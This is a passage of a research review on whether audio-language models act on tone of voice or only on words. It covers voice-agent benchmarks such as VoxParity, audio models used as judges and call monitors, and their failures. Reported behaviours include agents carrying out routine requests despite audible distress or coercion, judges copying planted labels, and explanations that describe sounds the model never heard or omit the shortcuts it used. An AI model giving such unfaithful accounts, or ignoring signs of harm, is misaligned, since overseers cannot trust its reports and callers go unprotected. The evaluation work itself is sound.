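The encoder explains at most part of the problem. Speaking style remains detectable through Whisper's last layer, and the clearest failure to perceive emotion was in Phi-4, whose encoder isn't Whisper-based. Transcription training probably contributes to poor performance on pitch and volume, since Pang and colleagues found that those signals fade in the later layers.

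The second cause has better evidence. Billa applied the logit lens to the speech in Ultravox and Qwen2-Audio and found fragments of a transcript forming inside the language model. By the last layer of Ultravox, 34% of the decoded tokens appeared in the true transcript. When he passed these fragments to a separate copy of the same language model, its topic labels for news stories agreed almost perfectly with Ultravox's. Their emotion labels hardly agreed, so the fragments can't account for everything the model does.

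Dropping transcription from the training tasks may not stop a model from turning speech into text internally. *Interleaved Speech Language Models Latently Work In Text* (2026) studied speech models trained only to predict the next token. In one based on Llama 3.2, the logit lens ranked the correct word among its top ten for about 62% of spoken words, and a linear probe did so for over 80%.

Billa also erased information while the models ran. Erasing the directions that predict text reduced accuracy to almost zero on every task, including a two-way sentiment test where guessing would score about 50%. The models had presumably stopped giving valid answers, so this result shows more about how badly the erasure disrupted them than about how they normally decide. Erasing pitch and loudness lowered Ultravox's emotion score by only 3 points and Qwen2-Audio's by 18. Billa takes the small drop as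 a sign that Ultravox has the acoustic information but barely uses it. However, erasing random directions lowered both models' emotion scores by more than 20 points, and he warns that the emotion results are fragile.

For the third cause, Koduru and colleagues cite the contrast between Qwen2-Audio and Qwen2.5-Omni. The two have similar encoders and related language models, but only Qwen2.5-Omni learned to produce speech, and that training favors keeping information about how people sound. This explanation may be right, but the models differ in other ways, including their projectors and training data. Chroma also learned to produce speech, yet its answers depend heavily on the words.

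An experiment that changes the training of a single model is more convincing. In *Modality Collapse as Mismatched Decoding*, Billa (2026) asked Ultravox to identify which of six emotions was expressed in each CREMA-D clip. It got 17.3% right, about the same as guessing, although a probe on its last layer got 55.7%. Billa then fine-tuned the language model on emotion labels without changing the encoder or projector. The model's accuracy rose to 61.8%, while the probe's rose only to 63.2%. The encoder had already been supplying most of the necessary information, but the language model had not been trained to use it.

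This experiment doesn't fully separate the second cause from the third, because new training data also changes a text-trained language model. Some of the gain may come from learning the answer format. The actors in CREMA-D say the same sentences in every emotion, so it is also unclear whether the improvement would hold when the words name a different emotion from the one in the voice.

### Does readable mean usable?

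A general objection to the claim that models hear the voice and ignore it is that a probe can easily detect information that the model cannot use. The probe learns from labelled examples which combination of activations to read, whereas the model can read only what its own training taught it to read.

Billa makes this precise with an idea from communication theory, the *mismatched decoder*, which is a receiver designed for one kind of signal that gets another. He defines the gap as

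$$\Delta_{\text{access}} = I(Z; S) - \mathrm{GMI}(S \mid q)$$

where $I(Z;S)$ is the information that the internal state $Z$ contains about a property $S$ of the speech, such as emotion. The second term, the generalised mutual information, is how much of it the model can extract with its fixed rule $q$ for scoring the next word. If that rule comes mostly from text, the gap can be large even when the encoder preserves everything.

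Billa found that most of the variation in the audio signal is of little use to the language model. Removing five directions that text hardly uses slightly improved Qwen2-Audio's predictions, even though those directions carried 97.6% of the variation. Removing five directions that text does use made the predictions worse, even though they carried only 1.8%.

The objection also fits the leakage results. By the last layer, style was easier to detect with a probe in Qwen2-Audio than in Qwen2.5-Omni, yet Qwen2.5-Omni's answers reflected style far more. A high probe score therefore doesn't predict that a model will use the information the probe detects.

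The strength of the objection depends on the cue. It is strong for emotion in Ultravox, which did no better than chance even without misleading words. Saying that the model ignored the emotion implies that it could have used it, but it had apparently never learned to turn that information into an answer. The objection fails for gender in Qwen2-Audio, which correctly identifies the speaker's gender in about 95% of ordinary recordings. That model can read and use the information, but it answers incorrectly when the speaker or the prompt claims a different gender.

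## Do models act on a voice they have recognised?

A voice agent can recognise that a caller is frightened and still act only on the caller's words. In three phone scenarios where the voice should have changed the decision, four commercial systems followed the words almost every time, although three of them identified the emotion when asked. A much larger benchmark shows that some newer systems act on the voice, mainly when their instructions include a rule for the situation.

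### Three phone calls

The crying 911 caller comes from one of three scenarios that Bartelds and colleagues built. In another, a bank's agent rings a customer to check an $8,400 wire transfer. The customer authorises it in a frightened voice, which can be a sign of coercion, so the agent should pass the case to staff. In the third, a recruiter for a food drive should notice that a caller's enthusiasm is sarcastic and so not sign them up.

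Every scenario has a control version in which the caller says the same opening words calmly or sincerely. GPT-5.5 wrote the caller's later lines without naming the emotion, and a synthesiser spoke them in the same manner as the opening. The researchers ran each version five times on each system and recorded the final decision.

The models' decisions followed the words in 119 of 120 runs. Half of those runs were controls, where following the words was correct. Only the other 60 could show whether the models act on the voice, and the decisions followed the words in 59 of them. In the remaining run, GPT-Realtime-2 didn't approve the frightened customer's transfer.

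Bartelds and colleagues then played each model the opening clips on their own, 20 times per clip, and asked whether the speaker sounded distressed, frightened or sarcastic. GPT-Realtime-2, Gemini 3.1 Flash Live and Qwen3.5-Omni Plus answered yes far more often for the emotional clips than for the controls, and Qwen3.5-Omni Plus made no mistakes. Qwen3.5-Omni Flash did badly. It called the calm bank customer frightened every time, and it reported sarcasm all 20 times for the sincere volunteer but only 4 times for the sarcastic one. Yet it made the same decisions as the other three, so nobody could tell from the decisions which systems could recognise the emotion.

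A yes-or-no question also cues a system to listen for something it might miss while handling a call. *Does the Voice Matter?* (Michael, Ellis and colleagues, 2026) reports a large effect of this kind in 30 real follow-up calls between patients and a clinical voice agent. When the prompt asked it to attend to delivery, Gemini 2.5 Pro flagged 23 of the 39 one-word replies that annotators had marked as frustrated. With a general prompt, it flagged 4. So when a model seems to ignore an emotion it can recognise, it may sometimes have failed to notice the emotion because it wasn't asked to listen for it.

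### Telling the system to listen

Bartelds and colleagues also tried two additions to the prompts. The *attend* instruction told the system to pay close attention to how the caller sounded. The *override* instruction added that it shouldn't close the call, approve the transfer or sign the person up on the words alone if the tone suggested distress, pressure or insincerity.

Only the bank scenario changed much. The table shows how many of five transfers each system escalated.

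| System | Attend, frightened voice | Attend, calm voice | Override, frightened voice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Live | 0 | 0 | 5 |
| GPT-Realtime-2 | 3 | 3 | 4 |
| Qwen3.5-Omni Plus | 1 | 0 | 4 |
| Qwen3.5-Omni Flash | 0 | 0 | 2 |

The attend instruction made GPT-Realtime-2 more cautious, but equally cautious with calm and frightened customers. The override instruction worked better. With it, the four systems together escalated 15 of 20 transfers requested by frightened customers, while each still approved the calm customer's transfer in four of five runs. Some of the systems cited the customer's voice as the reason.

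In the emergency scenario, the two instructions together changed one decision in 40. The systems mentioned the caller's distress more often but still closed the call. In the sarcastic volunteer scenario, only Gemini Live declined to sign the caller up, once under each instruction.

The scoring may explain part of this difference. It counts only how the call ended, so a dispatcher that asked several more questions before hanging up gets the same score as one that hung up at once. The simulated caller also kept insisting that all was well, and the basic prompt described the task as a "short, routine callback", which does little to encourage sending anyone. But the prompt doesn't explain the results in the volunteer scenario, where even the basic version told the agent to check whether the caller's agreement matched "their actual willingness". Every system still signed up the sarcastic caller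 in all five runs.

The study is too small to give reliable rates. All five runs of a condition start from the same synthetic clip, so they show how much a system's responses to that clip vary, not how it would treat five different callers. The emotions were audible, though. Five listeners heard the intended emotion in all 15 of their judgments, compared with 4 of 15 for the controls. The study did not test how people would make the same decisions.

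### One transcript, two correct actions

Mangla studied the same question on a much larger scale with VoxParity, a benchmark of 183 scenarios from 14 sectors, including healthcare, banking, aviation and debt collection. Each scenario has one transcript and at least two recordings of it. In every scenario except one control, the difference in sound is meant to change which action is correct.

For example, a utility customer agrees to have the supply disconnected on Friday. The agent should normally schedule the disconnection, but in one of the two recordings a medical monitor is beeping in the background, and there the agent should place a hold on the account because British energy rules protect vulnerable customers. In another scenario, a caller in debt offers forty dollars, "everything I have until Friday". The agent should take the payment if the caller is calm, but switch to a hardship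 review if the caller is sobbing.

The agent acts by making a *tool call*, a structured command to other software, such as one that processes a payment. The available calls include asking a question and handing over to a person. A program compares the agent's first call with the correct one and gives full, partial or no credit, so no language model has to judge the answer. Of the 309 clips in the main set, 206 contain a cue that may change the action and 103 are neutral. The cue is emotional delivery in 117 of the 206. Other cues include a second voice, background sound, a child's voice and noise over an important word.

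Mangla ran 28 systems from 11 companies in September 2026. Thirteen receive a recording as a file, nine are commercial realtime agents, and six are open models that ran on a local computer.

### The words-only null test

A system might score well on these calls from the words alone, so Mangla gave each system the exact transcripts as well as the recordings and measured how much better it did with the recordings.

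Even that gain might come from the words, because a recording can change which words get through. If noise covers the name of a drug, a speech recogniser may leave it out, and a text model will then ask the caller to repeat it without knowing there was any noise. To allow for this, Mangla ran the same comparison on a cascade that uses Whisper, and subtracted its gain:

$$D = (A_s - T_s) - (A_c - T_c)$$

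Here $A$ is the score from the recording, $T$ is the score from the exact transcript, $s$ is the system and $c$ is the cascade. This is a *difference of differences*. The numbers below are invented to show how it works.

| Invented example | Recording | Transcript | Gain | Gain minus the cascade's |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cascade | 36% | 33% | +3 | |
| Agent A | 48% | 30% | +18 | +15 |
| Agent B | 50% | 48% | +2 | −1 |

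Agent B scores higher than Agent A on the recordings, but it would score nearly as well from the words alone, whereas Agent A uses the sound. A real system passes the *words-only null test* if its $D$ is significantly above zero after correcting for the number of systems tested.

The test assumes a system that ignored the sound would gain as much from a recording as the cascade does. The cascade gained only 1 point on the clips with a cue (95% interval −2 to +5), so subtracting that gain made little difference.

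The test can't be run on five of the 28 systems because they don't accept a transcript. Eleven of the other 23 passed. Alibaba's Qwen3.8-Omni had the largest $D$, at 25 points, followed by Gemini 3.7 Flash at 23. Of the seven realtime agents, only a version of Gemini 2.5 passed, with a $D$ of 15 points. OpenAI's GPT-Realtime-2.1 had a $D$ of 5 points and didn't pass.

Both counts depend on borderline cases. Gemini 3.1 Flash Live, one of the systems that closed the call on the crying caller, narrowly failed with a $D$ of 9 points. If the seven clips with a masked word are left out, it passes, and the count for realtime agents becomes two of seven. Mistral's Voxtral Small passed, but mostly because it seldom made any tool call when it had only a transcript. It took the right action on every recording of a scenario only 2% of the time.

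This stricter count requires the right action on every recording, so it is harder to satisfy by luck. Gemini 3.7 Flash did best, adjusting correctly to the sound in 35% of 130 scenarios. The cascade did so in 5%, and only because its transcripts sometimes differed between recordings.

Few realtime agents passed, but live operation doesn't seem to lower scores in itself. Mangla compared realtime agents with file-based models from the same family, and the file-based model scored higher in five of seven comparisons, largely because the realtime agents made fewer tool calls. OpenAI's realtime agents, however, made more calls than its file-based models and scored higher.

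### The direction of the errors

A system can go wrong by following the words when the sound requires a protective action, or by taking a protective action when nothing is wrong. Mangla calls a clip *protective* if the sound requires a protective action but the words alone suggest the routine one. A *clean* clip has the same words but no such cue in the sound.

| | Routine request carried out on protective clips | Protective action on clean clips |
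|---|---|---|
| All 28 systems | 41% | 12% |
| Four leading systems | 34% | 18% |
| Cascade | 58% | 15% |
| Volunteers | 18% | 21% |

The leading systems are Gemini 3.7 Flash, Gemini 3.8 Flash, Qwen3.8-Omni and Xiaomi's MiMo-V2.6-Pro. About 20 volunteers played the calls as a browser game and chose from the same menus.

All 28 systems carried out the routine request on protective clips more often than they over-reacted on clean ones. This is partly due to the test's design, since the words on a protective clip always point to the wrong action. When the 23 systems that accept text had only the transcript, they carried out the request on 54% of protective clips. Giving them the audio reduced that rate by 12 points without making them over-react more, but they still carried out the request far too often.

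The leading systems clearly recognised the cue in some calls. Mangla asked each system separately what was audible in every clip and picked out several calls where the actions were poor.

| Call | What the sound adds | Leading systems that recognised it | Did what the words asked | Took the right action |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agreeing to a disconnection | A medical monitor | 4 of 4 | 3 | 0 |
| A silent 911 call | A man shouting a threat | 4 of 4 | 3 | 1 |
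| A hotel guest asking for help with bags | A frightened whisper | 4 of 4 | 2 | 1 |
| Refilling an inhaler prescription | Gasping for breath | 0 of 4 | 4 | 0 |

None of the 28 systems put the disconnection on hold or sent the breathless caller to a clinician. Higher stakes didn't seem to make systems more likely to act. When they recognised a protective cue, they acted on it 40% of the time in both life-safety calls and other calls.

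### Stated and unstated rules

In 104 of the 183 scenarios, the system's instructions include a policy that covers the situation. In the other 79, the system has to work out how to respond to the sound. Across the systems, nearly all of the advantage over the cascade comes from the scenarios with a policy. The table gives the average gain from sound, minus the cascade's gain.

| | Rule stated | Rule unstated |
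|---|---|---|
| Emotional delivery, four leading systems | +33 | 0 |
| Other cues, four leading systems | +47 | +24 |
| All cues, all 23 systems with a transcript | +18 | +1 |

When no rule covers the situation, even the leading systems gain no detectable advantage over the cascade from hearing the emotion (95% interval −11 to +11). They respond somewhat to other cues, such as a second person telling the caller what to say. Those cues often change the facts of the request, which may make the need for a different action more obvious.

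Scenarios with stated rules may also differ in other ways, so Mangla tested the effect of adding rules to scenarios that lacked them. A language model wrote the rules in the form "normally do X; if the caller sounds Y, do Z", and two systems repeated the calls with these rules in the prompt. Correct actions on the clips with a cue rose by 17 points in both systems. On emotional clips, they rose by 16 points for Gemini 3.7 Flash and 12 for Qwen3.5-Omni Plus, though the interval for Qwen's rise runs from 0 to 24.

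This confirms that rules help, but they may not work only by getting the model to use the voice. Gemini 3.7 Flash also improved by 18 points on the neutral clips, which suggests that the rules made each tool's purpose clearer. The model that wrote the rules had seen notes describing the intended response, so the rules were closer to hints than an ordinary company policy is.

### Panic and quiet distress

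The leading systems changed their actions far more for some of the emotions they recognised than for others. They took the action suggested by the words only 6% of the time when they heard acute alarm, such as panic, gasping or grief, but 52% of the time when they heard a quieter state, such as confusion, resignation, slurred speech or sarcasm.

All four systems, for instance, recognised the panic in "There's water everywhere", and none treated it as an ordinary insurance claim. They also recognised that an elderly person was slurring "I'm alright, dear", but all four carried on with a routine check-in.

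Loudness or overacting can't easily explain this. Mangla had the synthesiser render most of the quiet states as "strongly" as the alarm, and the systems followed the words over the voice just as often in those clips, at 50%. Stating the rule didn't solve the problem. The leading systems followed the words in 55% of the quiet states they recognised when the scenario stated its rule, and in 50% when it didn't.

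People are also less likely to act on quiet distress, so some of the difference comes from the calls themselves. The volunteers chose the action that the words called for on 7% of the alarm clips and 26% of the quiet ones. The leading systems did so on 19% and 57% of the same clips, including those where they didn't recognise the emotion. Mangla divided the emotions into these groups after seeing the results, so the contrast needs a new test.

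### Is it a mistake if nobody stated the rule?

One could defend the systems by arguing that an agent should follow its operator's instructions. A collections company may not want software to decide that a customer who sounds upset needs a hardship review, and a customer who has just offered to pay may not want that either. Mangla acknowledges that a reader might dispute the correct action in several of these calls, including the sobbing debtor's.

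But nobody can write a rule for every sound a caller might make. An employee who heard someone shout a threat during a silent emergency call wouldn't need a policy to see that it mattered. The volunteers had no written policies, yet they carried out the routine request 15 points less often than the leading systems did on the same protective clips.

That comparison is weaker than it looks. The volunteers may have done well partly because they were told during the game that "it's the caller's voice that tells you the right move". When Gemini 3.7 Flash received the same message and no policies, its score on the cue clips without stated rules rose by 15 points, but Qwen3.5-Omni Plus's score barely changed.

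Going ahead with a disconnection while a medical monitor beeps is a mistake whether or not the prompt mentions monitors, although the company that left the rule out shares the blame. It seems harsh to penalise an agent for not finding the exact protective step when the rule is unstated, but in every scenario it could also have asked a question or handed the call to a person, and neither counts as carrying out the routine request.

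Missing rules can't explain most of these errors. On protective clips with a cue, the systems took the action the words called for 43% of the time when the rule was unstated and 40% when it was stated. The two groups contain different scenarios, so this comparison doesn't directly measure the effect of stating a rule. But it suggests that a stated rule may do more to help a system that is already holding back choose the right protective step than to stop one that would otherwise proceed.

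### How clips got into the benchmark

Mangla estimates that perfect hearing would raise the leading systems' scores on cue clips by only 4 points, while perfect decisions would raise them by 28. If that is right, the main problem for these systems is now acting on the voice rather than recognising it. But the estimate depends on which clips were in the test, and a language model chose most of them.

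A Gemini model alone selected 247 of the 309 clips, accepting a clip if it detected the intended cue. On 61 clips that people rated, the model agreed with them only a third of the time, and in every disagreement it rejected a cue that people had accepted. It therefore probably filtered out many clips with cues that people can hear and models can't.

The recognition scores fit this explanation. On all the cue clips the volunteers played, the leading systems recognised 77% of the cues and the volunteers 79%, after a correction for guessing. On the 39 cue clips human listeners had approved, most of which the Gemini judge had rejected, the systems recognised 35% and the volunteers 75%. So the systems recognise cues about as well as people only on clips selected with a model's help. Better recognition would probably add more than 4 points on ordinary calls.

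The null test is less exposed to this problem. Clips that are easy for models to hear should make the test easier to pass, so the 12 failures are, if anything, more convincing. Synthetic speech doesn't seem to have created the effect, at least for Gemini 3.7 Flash, which beat the cascade by 30 points on cue clips that Mangla had recorded in person.

There are other reasons for caution. A single synthetic voice speaks in 298 of the 309 clips. One volunteer supplied 23% of the human answers, and there were too few volunteers to rank people against the leading systems. Mangla planned only the pass-or-fail results of the null test as confirmatory, and found the patterns involving rules and types of emotion while exploring the data.

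### Putting the voice into words

If a model recognises an emotion but doesn't use it, writing the emotion down might help, because the model can then draw on text when it decides. *Hear2Act* (Liu, Nayyeri and colleagues, 2026) tested this with a simulated customer who has three needs and doesn't mention them at first. Someone booking a flight, for example, might want it nonstop, short and in the daytime. The assistant can ask questions or recommend one of 11 options, and it succeeds if the conversation ends on the option that fits best.

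When a recommendation misses one of the two less important needs, the customer either states the problem or says something like "That could work..." in a hesitant voice. In the second case, the assistant has to hear the hesitation and ask what's wrong. The table shows how often two open models, Qwen2.5-Omni and Qwen2-Audio, succeeded on average across 480 scenarios.

| What the model received | Success, problem only in the voice |
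|---|---|
| Transcript | 14.3% |
| Recording | 15.9% |
| Recording and transcript | 15.1% |
| Transcript and the model's own written judgment of whether the customer was satisfied | 39.6% |
| Transcript and the correct judgment | 40.5% |

The recording alone barely helped Qwen2.5-Omni, even though the model could tell satisfied from unsatisfied customers in 85% of clips when that was its only task, compared with 92% for people. Once it had written down whether the customer was satisfied, it did almost as well as if it had been given the right answer. When customers stated their problems in words, success stayed around 50% in every condition.

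Some of the improvement may have come from the extra step of writing a judgment rather than from the audio. Liu and colleagues didn't test a version in which the model makes the same written judgment from the transcript alone, and they note that this leaves the audio's contribution uncertain. In a smaller test, five text-only models succeeded 34.8% of the time without labels and 68.1% with correct labels. Labelling every reply "unresolved" achieved more than half of that gain, raising success to 53.3%. A constant reminder that the customer might not be satisfied stopped many assistants from settling too early.

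Mangla got a much smaller benefit from a similar idea. When Gemini 3.7 Flash wrote a sentence about how the caller sounded before choosing an action, its score rose by only 3 points. Its descriptions were often too mild, such as "stressed and weary" for a sobbing caller. In 30 emotional calls where it took the routine action, the description understated, denied or mislabelled the emotion. In 22 of those, the model had picked the right emotion when asked directly.

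The written note probably leaves the model less to decide in Hear2Act than in the other task. In Hear2Act, the model writes down whether the customer is satisfied, which practically determines what to do next. A general description of a voice still leaves the model to judge how serious the situation is and what to do about it.

Better descriptions do help. Mangla supplied ones taken from the speech synthesiser's instructions, such as "a low, heavy, dejected voice close to tears". On emotional calls that came without a stated rule, Gemini 3.7 Flash acted correctly 40% of the time unaided, 57% when given a rule, 64% when given a description and 83% when given both. The figures with descriptions are upper limits, because real calls don't come with accurate descriptions. But they show that the model can usually choose the right action when it has both the emotion and the rule in writing.

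### Milder voices and newer systems

Most of the emotions in these tests are strong. Everyday frustration is subtler, and the newest models seem to miss it altogether. *Voice-Native LLMs Hear Frustration but Do Not Listen to It* (Luo, Lu and Salam, 2026) tested eight models, including Gemini 3.8 Flash and Meta's Muse Spark 1.3, on 353 questions recorded with neutral or frustrated wording and in a neutral or frustrated synthetic voice.

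When the words were neutral but the voice was frustrated, no model identified the frustration in more than 3.1% of clips. Ten people who judged short excerpts as frustrated or neutral were right 65.3% of the time, so the cue was faint but audible. Seven of the eight models recognised strong acted anger in at least 73% of clips, which rules out a general inability to hear emotion in those seven. The eighth, Muse Spark 1.3, recognised it in only 21%.

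The frustrated voice didn't detectably change how accurately seven of the models answered. This is good, because the answer to a maths problem shouldn't depend on the asker's mood. But as Luo and colleagues point out, a model that never reports the frustration hasn't shown that it can stay steady despite it. The study measured only answers, so it doesn't show whether an agent would act differently, for example by slowing down, apologising or calling for help.

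Gemini 3.8 Flash's results on mild frustration limit what one can conclude from VoxParity. The model is among the leading systems there, and its main difficulty with the strongly acted emotions in that benchmark is deciding what to do. With mild frustration, it fails at the earlier step of reporting the emotion. Michael and colleagues found something similar on real patient calls, where Gemini 3.8 Flash was slightly less accurate at spotting frustration from the audio than from the transcript.

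Newer releases don't consistently act on sound better than older ones. Mangla compared seven pairs of successive models, and the gain from sound clearly rose in two, fell in one and showed no detectable change in four. The largest rise was 20 points, from the open Qwen3-Omni to Qwen3.8-Omni. The fall was 5 points, from Gemini 3.7 Flash to Gemini 3.8 Flash.

Some recent voice systems leave the choice of action to a text model. OpenAI announced in September that developers could use GPT-Live-1 (*Build more natural voice experiences with GPT‑Live‑1 in the API*). Its successor, GPT-Live-1.1, followed on 19 November, according to 自由時報's *OpenAI開放GPT-Live-1.1語音模型 AI能邊聊天邊處理任務* (2026). Mangla couldn't include GPT-Live-1 in VoxParity because the system passes its tool calls to a text model. If the text model receives only the caller's words, it can't respond to fear in the caller's voice, even if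 GPT-Live-1 detects it. GPT-Live-1 would have to describe the fear in its request strongly enough for the text model to act on it.

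## Can audio models be trusted to judge or monitor speech?

Developers use audio-language models to grade other voice systems, and they could also use them to monitor live calls for distress, coercion or abuse. Both tasks depend on information that a transcript leaves out. Some models make some of these judgments well, such as picking the angrier of two recordings, but a small change in format can reduce their accuracy to chance. Developers therefore have to test each model on the task it will perform.

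*AudioJudge* (Manakul, Gan and colleagues, 2025) notes that human evaluation can be too expensive and argues that a prompted audio model simulates human preferences well. *Audio-Aware Large Language Models as Judges for Speaking Styles* (Chiang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) supports this, finding that Gemini 2.5 Pro agreed with human judges about as well as the humans agreed with each other. But a model can agree with people while making little use of the voice, for instance if the systems being judged that deliver their lines well also write better ones.

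Tests of monitoring have a similar weakness. In *LALM-as-a-Judge* (2026), Ivry and Watanabe asked audio models to score the safety of spoken dialogues from the audio, the transcript or both. They made the unsafe versions by rewriting one turn and synthesising the new words. Since the harm is in the words, a high score on this test wouldn't show that a monitor can detect fear in the voice of someone saying "everything's fine".

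### One sentence, two readings

Suppose two voice assistants answer a bereaved caller with the same sentence, "I'm so sorry, let's sort this out together." One says it gently and the other in the bright tone of an advert. Listeners might give the gentle reading 9 out of 10 and the bright one 3. An audio model that judges only the words would give both the same score, such as 8.

The judge's equal scores make the two assistants tie in a benchmark, but they do more damage in training. Many training methods reward a reply according to how far its score is above or below the average of the alternatives. With the listeners' scores, the average is 6, so the gentle reading gets +3 and the bright one gets −3. With the judge's scores, both get 0, and the assistant learns nothing about tone. If the bright reading had slightly better wording, the judge would reward it, and training would push the assistant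 towards the wrong voice.

A monitor that scores only the words gives "everything's fine" the same risk score whether the caller is calm or sobbing. Making it more sensitive doesn't help, because any alarm threshold flags both calls or neither.

Mangla notes that speech-recognition vendors who report caller "sentiment" document that they compute it from the transcript, not the audio. That may be good enough for finding customers who complain in words, but it is a poor way to find coercion. US guidance on elder fraud treats a second voice coaching the caller as a warning sign, and Mangla's Whisper transcripts left out 35 of 36 second voices and 11 of 13 background events.

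### Judging replies when only the voice changes

Miller, Chandra and Saligrama (2026), in *Do Audio Language Models Use Paralinguistic Evidence?*, tested whether a model judging speech uses the voice when the words are identical. They synthesised 189 neutrally worded sentences in two emotions each, such as anger and sadness, and wrote a suitable reply to each version. The judge hears one version and chooses between the two replies. If it uses only the words, it has no reason to change its choice when the voice changes, so it gets one version right and the other wrong, and scores 50% on average.

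The harder task uses 500 pairs of longer conversations. In one pair, a user asks for a seafood restaurant and the assistant finds none. Much later, the assistant gives an unclear answer about whether a hotel's bathrooms are clean. The user sounds frazzled from the first failure onwards in one version and only at the end in the other. The right reply apologises for whichever failure upset the user.

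For comparison, Miller and colleagues gave the judges both versions at once and asked them to match each with its reply. The table shows results when the judges were prompted to pay attention to the tone or, in the conversations, to when the tone changed.

| Judge | Sentence, one version | Sentence, both versions | Conversation, one version | Conversation, both versions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 65.3% | 91.0% | 51.6% | 66.4% |
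| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 60.1% | 86.0% | 54.5% | 65.8% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 58.7% | 83.1% | 53.0% | 79.4% |
| GPT-4o | 53.8% | 55.9% | 49.2% | 51.6% |
| Voxtral Small | 53.2% | 54.0% | 49.7% | 47.2% |
| Qwen2.5-Omni | 47.1% | 54.1% | 51.1% | 48.4% |
| People (median) | 63.0% | | 90.0% | |

On single sentences, the best model judge did about as well as a typical listener, so the low scores there partly reflect unclear clips or replies. The conversations are much stronger evidence against trusting the models, since people found them easy and every model scored close to chance.

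Gemini 3 Pro's accuracy falls from 91.0% with both versions to 65.3% with only one, and real evaluations rarely offer both. Some fall is natural, since it is easier to tell which of two voices is angrier than to label one voice. But under a standard model of perceptual comparisons, a judge that matches 91% of pairs correctly should still get about 83% right with one version if it doesn't favour either reply. The most likely reason for the shortfall is that Gemini favours the reply it finds better in general.

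Miller and colleagues also tested the two steps separately. Gemini 3 Pro named the right emotion for 76.5% of the sentences and, when told the emotion in writing, chose the right reply 96.6% of the time. When it had to judge from the recording, it still chose the wrong reply on 26% of the items where it had passed both checks. The researchers attribute these errors to a failure to combine the two skills, but lucky guesses could explain more than half of them. The emotion question has two options, so a judge that knew the answer 53% of the time and guessed the rest would score 76.5%. Nearly a third of its correct answers would be lucky guesses, and it would choose the wrong reply on about half of those items.

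GPT-4o named the emotion only 59.0% of the time, so its main problem comes earlier.

In the conversations, models struggled with more than hearing the user's emotion. Gemini 3 Pro identified the emotion in 88.9% of turns, but even with the correct emotion written beside every turn, it chose the right reply only 70.3% of the time. It often failed to work out what had upset the user. Asking for a score from 1 to 10 for each reply, as many evaluations do, didn't help. Three Gemini models gave the better reply the higher score 49% to 52% of the time, counting ties as half.

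### Choosing the better of two recordings

Audio models that judge speech synthesis have a more direct task. They hear two recordings and decide which better follows an instruction, such as to whisper or to stress a certain word. *ParaPairAudioBench* (Jeon, Jwa and colleagues, 2026) tests this with 5,175 pairs of natural recordings, covering speaking style, speed, emphasis, age and gender. In 2,415 pairs, neither recording is better, and the judge should call a tie.

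People averaged 79.2%, Gemini 2.5 Flash 61.5% and GPT-4o Audio 46.4%. SpeechJudge, a model trained specifically to compare recordings by how natural they sound, got 33.8%, which is no better than guessing.

The models did worst on ties, where neither recording was better. On speaking style, Gemini 2.5 Flash was right on 79.0% of the pairs with a better recording but only 18.0% of the ties. GPT-4o Audio was right on 69.0% and 3.8%, while people were right on about 86% of both. If a developer used one of these models to compare two equally good systems, it would usually pick a winner.

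Jeon and colleagues also report that Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 83.8% on style when both recordings contained the same sentence, but 36.6% when the sentences differed. They conclude that models rely heavily on the text when judging style.

Ties may account for most of that gap. The published scores imply that about 360 of the 1,440 style pairs use the same sentence in both recordings. SpeechJudge got about 236 of these right, but only about 12 of all 720 ties, so at least 224 of the 360 weren't ties. Ties therefore make up at most 38% of the same-sentence pairs and at least 54% of the others. If none of the same-sentence pairs were ties, Gemini's scores excluding ties would be about 84% with the same sentence and 74% with different ones, and GPT-4o Audio would do slightly better with different sentences. The models clearly have trouble recognising ties, but it is uncertain how much the wording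 distracts them.

### Labels, order and file format

A judge often receives text about a recording along with the recording itself. In *Auditing Protocol-Level Shortcuts in Large Audio Language Model Judges for Speech Evaluation*, Park, Chan and colleagues (2026) gave six judges each clip with a written description that included a wrong emotion label from a classifier. Five of the six then named the right emotion at most 10% of the time. With the audio alone, Gemini 3 Flash had named the right emotion 47% of the time.

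Most of the judges ignored a wrong label for the *language* of a clip. Park and colleagues conclude that judges copy a label only when they can't check it against the audio. But the description included a transcript, and five of the six judges could name the language from the transcript at least 96% of the time, so they didn't need the audio to reject the label. A simpler version of the test, without the transcript, supports the conclusion better. In that version, Gemini 3 Flash never repeated a wrong language label but repeated a wrong emotion label on 58% to 85% of clips, depending on where the label appeared in the prompt.

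If a company adds an audio model to a call-monitoring system that already labels sentiment from transcripts, and gives the model those labels, the model may simply repeat them.

Park and colleagues also had the judges compare two clips in both orders. Their *position-lock rate* is

$$\ell = \Pr[\mathrm{ans}(AB) = \mathrm{ans}(BA)]$$

the share of pairs for which the judge picks the same position, first or second, both times. A judge that follows the sound should switch positions when the clips do. Qwen3-Omni's "Thinking" version had a rate of 100% on all four kinds of comparison, so its verdicts contained no information about the clips.

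Gemini 3 Flash did far better. When the clips were joined in one file, it picked the angry clip over the neutral one 92% of the time, and it picked the clip by the same speaker as a reference 88% of the time. When the clips were in separate files, its accuracy on emotion hardly changed, but its accuracy on speakers fell to 50% because it picked the same position every time.

### Do a judge's reasons show what it used?

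An audio model's explanation of its verdict may be unreliable. In answers that Xiong and colleagues collected from GPT-4o-Audio, the model cited "intensity and sharpness" in a happy voice when the words and the prompt suggested anger. When they suggested neutrality, it described a happy voice as "neutral and calm" and cited the way the statement was delivered. Happy speech can be intense, so the first explanation might be partly true. But together, the explanations suggest that the model described the voice to match an answer it had taken from the text, much as GPT-Realtime-2 described Italian vowels in an Australian voice.

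In *Investigating Faithfulness in Large Audio Language Models*, Mousavi, Jain and colleagues (2025) studied this more systematically in Qwen2.5-Omni and a version of Audio Flamingo 3 that reasons before it answers. They replaced recordings with silence and had another model rate how closely the new reasoning matched the original, from 1 (contradictory) to 5 (identical in meaning). Audio Flamingo 3 scored 3.65 on one general test of sounds, so it often reasoned about silence much as it had about the recording. Qwen2.5-Omni more often reported that it couldn't hear anything. The ratings are a rough guide, since two explanations can resemble each other just because they address the same question.

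When the researchers then edited the written reasoning, rewording it hardly changed the answers, but cutting it short, adding mistakes or replacing it with filler text did. The reasoning therefore helps determine the answer, which makes it a *faithful* explanation in one sense, but it can still be based on sounds the model never heard. When a voice added to the recording repeated a wrong answer, Audio Flamingo 3's accuracy at identifying animals fell from about 75% to about 25%.

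A model's explanation can also leave out what influenced its verdict. *The Silent Judge* (Mari Oriyad, Rohban and Soleymani) found that text-only judges rely on shortcuts planted in the prompt without acknowledging them. Changing the sound and seeing whether the verdict changes is a better check than asking the model for its reasons.

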